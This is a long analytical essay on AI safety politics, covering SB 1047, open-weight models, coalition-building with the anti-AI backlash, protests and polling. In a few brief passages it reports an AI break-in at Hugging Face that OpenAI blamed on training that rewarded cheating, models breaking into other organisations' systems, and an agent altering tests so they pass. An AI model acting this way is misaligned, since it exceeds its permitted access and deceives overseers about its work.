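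After these changes, almost no open source developer would have had any duties under the bill. The maintainers of the imaginary calendar program could have built any model into it, because the bill regulated the training and release of models rather than the software that uses them. Someone who spent $2,000 fine-tuning a model on the program's documentation would have been far below the $10 million cost threshold. The bill's opponents also included Google, Meta and OpenAI, which is some evidence against the claim that it would entrench large firms.

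The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on the open source objection. His actual reasoning should worry open source developers more than the bill did, because a law without a size threshold would apply to many more of them.

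### What exemptions can and cannot fix

Later laws have tried to protect small and open developers in different ways. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model, if they release the model under a free and open source licence and publish its weights and basic technical information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which succeeded SB 1047 as templates for state law, put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

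These thresholds largely answer the objection about cost. A volunteer project has almost no revenue, and a start-up that can pay for a $100 million training run can afford an auditor. The thresholds track danger less closely, because how much a model could help a bomb-maker does not depend on its owner's revenue.

The objection about the most capable open-weight models remains. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, monitor their use, or stop someone from training away the model's refusals. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do all three, so the same rule is harder to satisfy for a developer who releases the weights. Safety advocates answer that it is harder because releasing the weights is more dangerous. Supporters of open models reply that outsiders need the weights to find flaws, and that exclusive control by a few companies is also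 dangerous. No exemption can satisfy both sides, because they disagree about whether anyone should release such a model.

Large companies are also on both sides of this. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, those four companies warned in July 2026 against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. In September, the developer Jake Gold went further. His *An open letter to Dario* (2026) urged Anthropic's chief executive to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold expects this to slow the race, at real cost to Anthropic. The law would do so by making every release irreversible, which many safety advocates want to avoid.

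In September Newsom ordered new AI safety plans for California that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include independent testing at every stage of development and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) says that the baseline standards would apply to "all AI developers". Taken literally, that would include a student training a small model at home. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the panel behind the proposals was concerned with catastrophic risk, so the legislature may well add a threshold. But a shutdown order could not reach copies of an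 open-weight model on thousands of private machines.

### Andrew Ng and the "anti-AI coalition"

Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI and has taught machine learning to many programmers, is optimistic about AI. In the March 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng says that an "anti-AI coalition" keeps looking for new arguments to slow AI down. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but criticises organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. According to Ng, the extinction message failed, so campaigners have moved on to warfare, the environment, jobs and children.

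Ng takes each of these concerns seriously but thinks one-sided campaigns about them lead to bad law. The letter mainly compares AI to nuclear power. Ng says oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear power, and that the resulting shortage of plants caused millions of early deaths from air pollution. Ng accuses large companies of calling AI dangerous to block free open source competitors. Ng wants government to restrict harmful applications of AI rather than its development, and supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit development, because a single state could otherwise hold back the whole country.

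Campaigners do test messages in this way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, while harm closer to home, such as job loss or damage to mental health, raises concern. This supports Ng's description of the tactic but doesn't show that the messages are false, and Ng agrees that several of the underlying problems are real. David Sacks, a technology investor, blames American pessimism about AI on "propaganda money" from the foundation Open Philanthropy. His evidence, reported by Fortune (2025), is a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll likewise doesn't show that one foundation's grants caused the difference, which could have many other causes.

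The strongest argument against Ng's position is the break-in at Hugging Face, four months after the letter. The models involved were unreleased and nobody had deployed them in an application, so a law that restricted only harmful applications would not have covered them. Hugging Face is central to the open source community that Ng wants to protect, and was among the organisations that had objected to SB 1047.

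Ng's newsletter, The Batch, still prefers better engineering to a pause in development, and says that practical defences already exist and "model builders just have to use them". It also reports OpenAI's admission that monitors reading the models' reasoning would have flagged the breach more than a day in advance if the company had switched them on for those tests. Requiring a handful of companies to use a safeguard they already have is a much smaller step than a pause, and it would put no burden on unpaid maintainers. Anthropic has since cut its internal tests off from the live internet, and OpenAI says it has done the same for its riskier research. Ng could cite these changes as evidence that companies learn without being required to, but both companies made them only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

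## The case for bringing the backlash into a safety coalition

Some safety advocates want to work with people who are hostile to AI for other reasons, including people who think the warnings about extinction are advertising. They argue that such people can help slow dangerous development even if they never believe in the danger. Some of these advocates point to SB 1047, which failed even after its supporters had softened it several times. They reason that if even that bill was too much, no useful law will pass until many more people demand one.

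### Three ways hostility could slow AI

One version of the argument starts with AI's unpopularity in the United States. In the polling it relies on, Americans who expected AI to be bad for the country outnumbered those who expected it to be good by 18 percentage points. That margin was between those against fracking (9 points) and the use of race in college admissions (23 points), although the questions differed. The margin against using AI to track workers' movements was much larger, at 46 points. Forty-three per cent expected AI to harm them personally, and 24 per cent expected to benefit. Fifty-eight per cent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried that it would go too far.

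But few people cared much. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, under 0.5 per cent named anything to do with computers or technology. That figure is probably higher now, since the resignations of September 2026 put AI risk in the news. Even in late November, though, Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

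The argument is that dislike this widespread can slow AI in three ways.

Public hostility to AI makes it easier for people with some power over AI to use that power. At the start of the twentieth century, American journalists investigated the trusts, the monopolies of the time, because they knew that readers resented these companies. The stories sold papers and deepened the resentment, which helped President Theodore Roosevelt break up some of the trusts. Similarly, an employee who is thinking of leaking a document from an AI company may lose their career whether or not the public listens, but the leak looks more worthwhile if the public is likely to listen.

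Companies also try to appease the public. BP began to present itself as "Beyond Petroleum" in about 2001, and ExxonMobil published reports on climate risk in 2018 after years of pressure from investors. Much of this was public relations, but a promise gives campaigners, investors and regulators something to quote back at the company. On this view, if BP had not adopted its slogan, it would probably have promised nothing.

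Finally, hostility creates political obstacles, since public opinion is generally more effective at stopping things than at starting them. Public opinion helped to defeat the Keystone XL oil pipeline extension and Donald Trump's attempt to repeal Obamacare. For AI, the obstacles could include a city ban on facial recognition, a fight over a data centre, or an investigation by a state attorney general who wants to be re-elected. Even a failed measure can show a company that some official may gain by opposing it, which gives the company a reason to spend more on safety, or at least on its image.

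A developer who objects to AI over copyright or energy use could help a safety coalition without coming to fear extinction. Advocates who accept this argument tend not to worry much about people disliking AI for the "wrong" reasons. They would talk more about job loss and surveillance, which frighten more people, and accept that some anti-AI stories will do more harm than good.

The historical examples are selected successes, though, and friction does not target particular risks. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, for example, does not affect how a company tests a model for dangerous abilities. Only the first of the three mechanisms has an example that ended in national policy aimed at the companies themselves, and in that case Roosevelt was enforcing an existing antitrust law.

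### The same opponent

An adviser to the Guardrails Alliance makes a more combative version of the case. The group is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), the adviser, who ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, tells safety advocates that they are in an old-fashioned fight against corporate power.

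The argument is that any law that greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, such as a pause in developing the most capable models, will also reduce the profits of the companies that build them. The companies will therefore resist it, including Anthropic, which now has shareholders to satisfy. Laws against other harms also cut profits, for example by stopping an insurer from using AI to deny people health benefits or by keeping chatbots out of schools. On this view, people who want any of these laws face the same opponent and should fight it together. themayadecline adds that these other harms weaken society's ability to withstand a catastrophe, and that the struggle will last for decades, so one bill will not settle it.

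The claim about a common opponent holds up fairly well. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* describes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one of several major opponents of the Californian bill, with a particularly public and confrontational campaign. Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026) reports that the firm now helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million that backs candidates who favour light AI regulation. A union that wants limits on AI at work and a safety group that wants mandatory testing could both face opposition funded by that money.

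The claim about profits is too broad, because some safety measures are cheap. OpenAI, for instance, could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face early by turning on monitors it already had. A member of Encode, a group that campaigned for the Californian and New York laws, conceded in an interview published by Qureshi that many companies wrote safety plans voluntarily before the laws required them. A company might accept rules like these and still fight hard over jobs or copyright. themayadecline, who calls a bill circulated by Anthropic "milquetoast", would probably answer that such rules are too weak to count. But then the coalition can only be certain of a shared opponent when it pursues the most ambitious laws, which are also the hardest to pass.

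### Why the movement might need ordinary people

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men, some carrying signs that few passers-by could have understood. One read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", referring to the chips that run AI models.

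The AI safety movement is small partly by choice. For years its members preferred to talk to researchers, executives and officials, because they feared publicity would set off a race to build dangerous AI. The fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But avoiding publicity left the movement with hardly any support among voters. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

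Transformer concludes that legislatures may not discuss extinction risk at all unless it is combined with other causes. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the campaign group Humans First, expects that Congress will pass something on AI and that whichever groups take part will shape it. McCoy sees lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of a few investors and executives gathering enormous power while answering to nobody, which also worries safety advocates. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, talks about taking "side roads to get to the destination".

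*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to the field, makes a similar case. It calls extinction the field's "least mobilising frame" and suggests that industry lobbyists will defeat safeguards that lack organised public support.

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that partisan allies are unlikely to make AI safety a partisan issue when most people already agree. When Sanders criticised Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates, many right-wing commentators said that they disliked him but agreed. The post also cites Trump's retreat on tariffs under intensely partisan criticism. Both examples are convenient and neither concerns AI risk, but they show that a popular cause doesn't necessarily lose support when a partisan figure takes it up.

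Transformer acknowledges that there are no hard numbers showing that a more diverse movement would make AI regulation easier to pass. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a broad movement would drop extinction risk from its demands altogether.

### The Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly

The Pro-Human Declaration is the most developed attempt at such an alliance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, announced it in New Orleans on 4 March 2026. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, reports that participants wrote it over several workshops. Its 33 principles fall under five headings: keeping people in control of AI, preventing the concentration of power, protecting what is distinctive in human life, preserving individual freedom, and holding AI companies accountable for the harm they do.

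The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes AI risk regulation in its strongest form under the heading on human control. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It also calls for an off-switch on powerful systems. Other principles have more to do with everyday life, such as requiring labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot. Under the declaration, executives could face criminal charges for some of the worst harms.

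The organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include unions for teachers and actors, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders, and the consumer group Public Citizen. Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against extinction risk, endorsed it too. Individual supporters include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. None of the organisations is mainly an association of software developers. Their closest representative is probably Meredith Whittaker, who leads the foundation behind the open source messaging app Signal.

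The organisers could point to public support. *AI Principles* (2026) polled 1,004 likely voters in February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. According to the results published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69 per cent agreed with the prohibition on superintelligence and 9 per cent disagreed. But it is easy to agree with a principle presented without trade-offs, and most of the voters had not yet heard much argument against such a ban.

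Several hundred people attended the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute hosted in Washington in mid-September. Sanders and Bannon both gave speeches (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*), a pairing that Janssen (2026) attributes to the growing backlash in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. Both men attacked the "corporate oligarchs" behind AI (Mining Journal, 2026, *The rise of AI populism*). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also spoke (Common Dreams, 2026, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*).

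The people who launched the declaration and spoke at the Assembly had different complaints and remedies.

| Who | Complaint | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | A reckless race to replace humans, harm to children, power in few hands | The 33 principles |
| Michael Toscano, Institute for Family Studies | A "transhumanist project" to supplant people and families | AI that serves families, workers and the common good |
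| Bernie Sanders | Tens of millions of lost jobs, an idle Congress | A treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Steve Bannon | Corporate oligarchs, a Congress too slow to act | Presidential action to slow AI, no American chips for China |
| Greg Casar | An AI arms race | An end to the race, through a bill with Sanders that has the same aims as the treaty |

Sanders's speech is the best example of the alliance working as its supporters hope. He began with jobs and ended by demanding a treaty on superintelligence. The alliance is less united on China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate with Xi Jinping, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips. A president could do both, perhaps using access to chips as leverage in the negotiations, but one who had to choose would disappoint either Sanders or Bannon.

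### What developers could add

Nearly all of this reasoning is about the public. Transformer lists workers, along with customers, investors and voters, among the people with the most leverage over AI companies, but it doesn't single out programmers. Extending the case to developers who dislike AI is therefore mostly an inference, though some documented cases are relevant.

Tech employees, unions and parents funded the launch of the Guardrails Alliance in June 2026. According to Constantin, it had about $5 million and hoped to reach $15 million, still a small fraction of what Leading the Future had. The tech employees' donations are the clearest sign of tech workers joining such a coalition, but these donors may be designers or managers rather than developers, and they may be happy to use AI while wanting rules for it.

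**Technical credibility.** Alex Bores worked for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, before he entered the New York State Assembly and wrote what Wimbish calls the strongest AI safety regulation in the country. Spitfire News reports that Bores says he quit over Palantir's surveillance work for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and that this is part of why he wants to regulate the largest AI companies. In at least one case, then, a grievance about present-day surveillance helped lead to a law about severe risks. Opponents have also used his time at Palantir against him, and a Palantir co-founder helped pay for advertisements accusing him of profiting from the same surveillance technology.

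Developers can also use their credibility against safety advocates. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan traces the safety movement to a community he associates with abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy. He thinks this history matters now that former members are asking for the public's trust. Readers who respect Duncan as an engineer may become less willing to support a law these former members propose.

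Developers can describe AI failures they have seen themselves. A developer who tells an agent to make the tests pass, then finds that it has altered the tests, has seen a small example of the problem OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face break-in, which was training that rewarded cheating. A legislator could follow that story without any theory about superintelligence. But no clear case has yet emerged of such a complaint leading to a risk law, and the developer may instead conclude that a tool this unreliable could never threaten anyone.

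**Access inside companies.** Coxon's resignation note carried weight because he had spent three years working on the training of large models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the note, quoted by Duncan, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation roused the public, which reverses the first mechanism, where public anger prompts a resignation. But Coxon feared the technology's power, so he poorly represents programmers who think it barely works. Most programmers who dislike AI work at banks, hospitals or software firms, where they can't see unreleased models.

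A refusal to build the most capable models would have to come from a small group, because Wiblin estimates that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligent AI. They would be hard to replace if many of them stopped, but if only a few stop, or one company does, a rival can take the work. In a newsletter from early 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in weapons that select and kill targets without human control. The Pentagon cancelled the contract and made one with OpenAI that allowed this use.

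Other developers can refuse to deploy or buy AI tools. Sherman wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business", and programmers are among the industry's most important customers. However, there is no documented boycott by developers aimed at winning a safety law. Layoffs that companies link to AI give developers a grievance but also make it riskier to act on it. The same newsletter reported a wave of such layoffs, in which the software company Atlassian cut 10 per cent of its staff and the payments company Block cut 40 per cent.

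### Does a shared opponent produce a shared law?

The backlash and the safety movement sometimes at least share a demand. Guardrails Action, a group linked by name and purpose to the super PAC, wrote to candidates in October 2026. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reports that it threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to those who would not commit to safety regulation. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign the same day against industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts. A populist organisation was using safety to decide whom to support, which is what the coalition's advocates want.

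But groups that share an opponent often find it easiest to agree on measures against that opponent. At the Humans First meeting that Spitfire News attended, organisers discussed everyday worries about AI and a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A candidate could keep that pledge and still vote against every AI risk law. When the Guardrails Alliance launched, its co-founder Shaunna Thomas described a goal that only partly overlaps with AI safety. According to Blavity, she told the New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector.

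People can also be hostile to the AI companies and still reject a new safety law. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, are as hostile to the companies as anyone at the Assembly, which took place that same week. They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown because they are rapidly spending their investors' money, and they ask why Congress should panic when it "could just use existing laws". Wimbish has also written admiringly about Bores and his safety law, so even a single journalist who is hostile to the industry can favor one law and reject another, depending on who seems to be asking for it.

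The declaration avoids such disputes by staying general. Its signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a teachers' union that signed has not promised to lobby for a ban on superintelligence, let alone to give up something else for it. A bill has to be more exact, and the weaker partner in a coalition can lose out when it is drafted. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. It criticises a populist bill for an American moratorium that never defined "safe" or "effective" and had nothing on how to reach an international treaty. Sanders did ask for a treaty at the Assembly, so populists can adopt the junior partner's ideas, but a speech doesn't have to define its terms as a bill does.

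The hardest test of such a coalition is a bargain that offers safety advocates something their allies oppose. In *The flood*, Leicht describes a federal draft bill that offered real safety gains in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan that ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

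Leicht thinks the groups failed to weigh the safety gains at all. They may also have thought they could get a better deal later, and the state laws they were defending include some of the only American rules on severe AI risks. Either way, having a shared opponent was enough to unite people against a bill, but it has not yet led to a federal one being passed.

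## The case for keeping AI safety apart from the backlash

Some supporters of AI risk regulation think allying with the backlash would damage their cause. They expect a movement built on hostility to AI to demand laws that do little about severe risks, and they expect safety groups to share the blame for the movement's worst behaviour. Leicht, who faulted safety groups for rejecting the federal draft bill, has made this case most fully.

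### Mixed motives and drifting demands

In the September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht agrees with the coalition's supporters that a mass movement would have to recruit people mainly through concerns other than loss of control. It would therefore need simple demands that all its members could support.

AI safety policy changes too fast for a mass movement. If one had formed around a pause at the abilities of GPT-4, or a training limit of about 10²⁵ operations, its demand would be unworkable today. A few experts can drop an outdated proposal, but people who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Some apparent victories may also backfire, as when a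 company keeps a model off the market but continues to use it internally.

Leicht therefore expects more popular causes to take over such a movement. He cites the successful single-issue campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different motives, who then failed to carry their success over to another issue. But many of those voters have since regrouped behind Nigel Farage's new party, Reform UK, so a movement can continue after its first demand is met. Campaigners can also ask for a regulator instead of a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act still uses the 10²⁵ threshold, but it lets the European Commission change it.

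### Astroturfing and guilt by association

In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, and Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the public anger was genuine. A legislator cares about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what millions of other voters feel. If safety funders turn out to have recruited the activists, the legislator may see astroturfing (an organised campaign passed off as spontaneous) and dismiss them, along with people who were angry all along.

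Opponents could now use the case of Humans First. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reports that the group grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work. The chair of Humans First, the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, says social media and the lack of regulation drew her in. Her grievance sounds sincere, whoever set up the group. Opponents make the accusation anyway, as Sacks did with his remark about "propaganda money". Disclosing who pays for a campaign at least prevents its funding from being exposed later.

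Leicht also worries about experts' credibility. Few people know AI safety well, so protesters who behave badly can shape what a legislator thinks of every safety researcher. He says the field already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and safety donor later convicted of fraud.

Policies that experts win by relying on their credibility can be easy to undo. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the successes of quiet advocacy, but President Trump rescinded the order.

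### Four meanings of "stop AI"

A conflationary alliance is held together by a word or slogan that its members understand differently. For example, four people at a rally might carry signs reading "Stop AI" but each mean something different by it.

| Who | What the sign means | The bill they want | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An illustrator | No AI art | Consent and payment for training on artwork | Build a more dangerous model from other data |
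| A call-centre worker | No layoffs | Limits on replacing staff with AI | Develop stronger models for its own use |
| A resident | No data centre here | A local building ban | Build somewhere else |
| A safety advocate | No superintelligence | A ban on training beyond a set level, and a treaty | Sell today's art generators and phone agents |

The safety advocate and the other three would be equally disappointed by each other's bills. A programmer who is sick of AI pull requests could carry the same sign but want only a rule for one project, not a bill. The resident's problem is real. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a developer that withdrew a data centre proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar one a hundred miles away.

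In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects an anti-AI coalition to drop its safety provisions first when it has to write a bill, because the other groups in the coalition have more lobbyists and voters behind them. He thinks a weakened law is a bigger problem for AI than for climate change, where a weak law still cuts some emissions. An American pause without a treaty could move chips, money and researchers to countries with fewer controls, where the danger would remain and be harder to control.

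The bill Leicht was criticising kept more of the safety agenda than this suggests. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centres, but as a reader of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* pointed out, their bill would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risks from AI. Leicht knew about the export ban but expected supply chains to adapt. There was also still no treaty, and he thought politicians in a hurry would put one off.

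A coalition can avoid some of this confusion by agreeing on a remedy instead of a slogan. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. That rule would admit an illustrator who backs a pause but exclude one who only wants royalties. It would also make the movement smaller. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest at Social Change Lab, says the climate movement can tolerate much internal disagreement because everyone in it wants less warming. She is unsure whether AI groups could find a similar goal, but suggests they meet regularly to look for one.

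### Research and partisanship

People who reject AI altogether may also refuse to support technical safety research. Much of this research requires building and running models, for example to study their internal workings or to use one model to monitor another. A developer who considers using AI a form of complicity could easily see a public laboratory for such work as complicit too. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" with a bad understanding of the problem. His example was the argument over how much water data centres use.

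Even if allies behave as predicted, that may be good enough. A union can support mandatory incident reports without having an opinion on how to study a model's internals. Research depends more on money and specialists than on support from a majority of voters. The main danger is a broad ban that also stops safety researchers from running models, but a bill can exempt them.

The other fear is that AI safety will become one party's cause and the other will oppose it by reflex. De Simone says this happened to climate change in the United States and that his movement must avoid it "at all costs". Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, explains why the backlash might drift towards the Democrats. Republicans would risk their alliance with technology investors by turning against AI, and they are in office while it spreads.

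The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the Sanders bill, while the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it. So far, the split seems to be between moderates and populists at least as much as between the parties.

Some experiments also suggest that AI may not polarise people as earlier economic shocks did. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries. The messages shifted policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. These results ease the worry about polarisation, but they also weaken the case for an alliance meant to mobilise people. The messages were about jobs and automation, so warnings of catastrophe might have different effects.

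### A protest and a primary

On 28 February 2026, Pause AI held a protest in the UK with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could wipe out humanity, attended and wrote that "most of the speeches were frankly dumb" and that the mood was "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". Hazelden supports groups working together despite deep disagreements, but did not feel that the other side was cooperating. Brian Merchant, who writes about labour and technology, described the opposite complaint from some on the left, telling Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

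A few days after the protest, the two camps backed rival candidates in a Democratic primary in North Carolina. Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, a county commissioner, against Representative Valerie Foushee. Jobs and Democracy PAC, funded by Anthropic and led by the safety advocate Brad Carson, supported Foushee. According to Fox News, the PAC spent more than $1.6 million for Foushee, and progressive groups provided nearly $2 million in support for Allam. Foushee won by less than one percentage point.

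Allam made the PAC an issue. In an advertisement quoted by The Intercept (2026), she attacked Foushee for benefiting from money linked to the company that "powered Trump's attacks on Iran", a reference to reports that the military had used Claude in the strikes. When she conceded, she said, "The AI lobby just bought their first seat in Congress," according to WUNC (2026). Foushee's statement listed "regulate AI" among her priorities.

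The candidates' main disagreement about AI was over data centres. NBC News' *Rep. Valerie Foushee defeats progressive challenger Nida Allam in North Carolina primary* reports that Foushee wanted federal standards for data centres' effects on local environments and infrastructure, while Allam supported a national moratorium on building them. Neither policy was aimed at severe risks from AI, so a safety advocate could reasonably have preferred either candidate.

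A similar clash followed in the Illinois primaries later that month, where Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic's PAC and its industry rival had both opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy AI regulation. People who favour separation can say this proves how far apart the camps are. But staying apart did not protect the safety side's reputation, since many progressives in North Carolina now know its main PAC as "the AI lobby".

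### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the authorities accused Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling there to kill Altman and, less than an hour after the attack, threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

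The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's residence had written about human extinction, so many people blamed the safety movement. Some commentators called him a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group, said he had never been a member. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticising the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

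Safety groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), issued the same day, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". The wider public was less united. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) contrasts safety advocates' condemnation with the reaction on Instagram, and Transformer says some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated. In Indiana that month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a councilman who had approved a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

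The attack on Altman's home supports Leicht's warning about guilt by association, since a few dozen chat messages were enough to link PauseAI to a firebomb. It is weaker evidence for keeping the safety movement apart from the backlash. The suspect wrote about extinction, the movement's own subject, so PauseAI would have faced the accusation even if it had kept its distance from unions and artists. The celebrations of the attack do suggest that a broader movement would include people its leaders would have to disown.

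Transformer draws a lesson nearly opposite to Leicht's. It suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action. That is possible, but nobody can know whether a bigger movement would have calmed this man.

### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more extreme members. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public does not distinguish between the two groups.

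*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the second, participants read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The researchers separately varied its tactics, describing the group as either holding peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

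| Average rating of the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group violent |
|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with it | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The first experiment, about animal rights, had a similar result, with support for the moderates rising from 5.01 to 5.25 on a different scale. Both gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radicals fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when they used radical tactics, about four times as much as the moderates gained.

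Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. A peaceful group that demands a total ban on advanced AI has a radical aim but ordinary tactics, so these results give little reason to think it would increase support for a group asking for safety tests. It probably wouldn't reduce that support either.

Disruptive but nonviolent protest falls between the two conditions, because the radical groups in both experiments went further than blocking roads. The best evidence on it comes from a real campaign, Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The campaign was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Transformer also quotes Rogers, of the same organisation, warning that violence "can bring the whole movement down".

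In the experiments, moderates gained support after participants read about violence by a radical group, which at face value suggests the opposite. But Simpson and colleagues described two separate groups, one right after the other, which makes a favourable contrast more likely. They warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the groups are the same. Commentators tried to do this when they called Altman's alleged attacker a PauseAI activist. Support for the movements' wider policies also did not rise in the experiments, so a violent flank might increase sympathy for a moderate group without gaining votes for its bill.

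Later studies had similar results. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments, with 485 and 455 people. In the first, a radical flank increased support for moderates, and in the second it reduced support for the radicals. *They're going too far*, a study of 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. PauseAI's quick condemnation was therefore probably good strategy as well as the decent thing to do.

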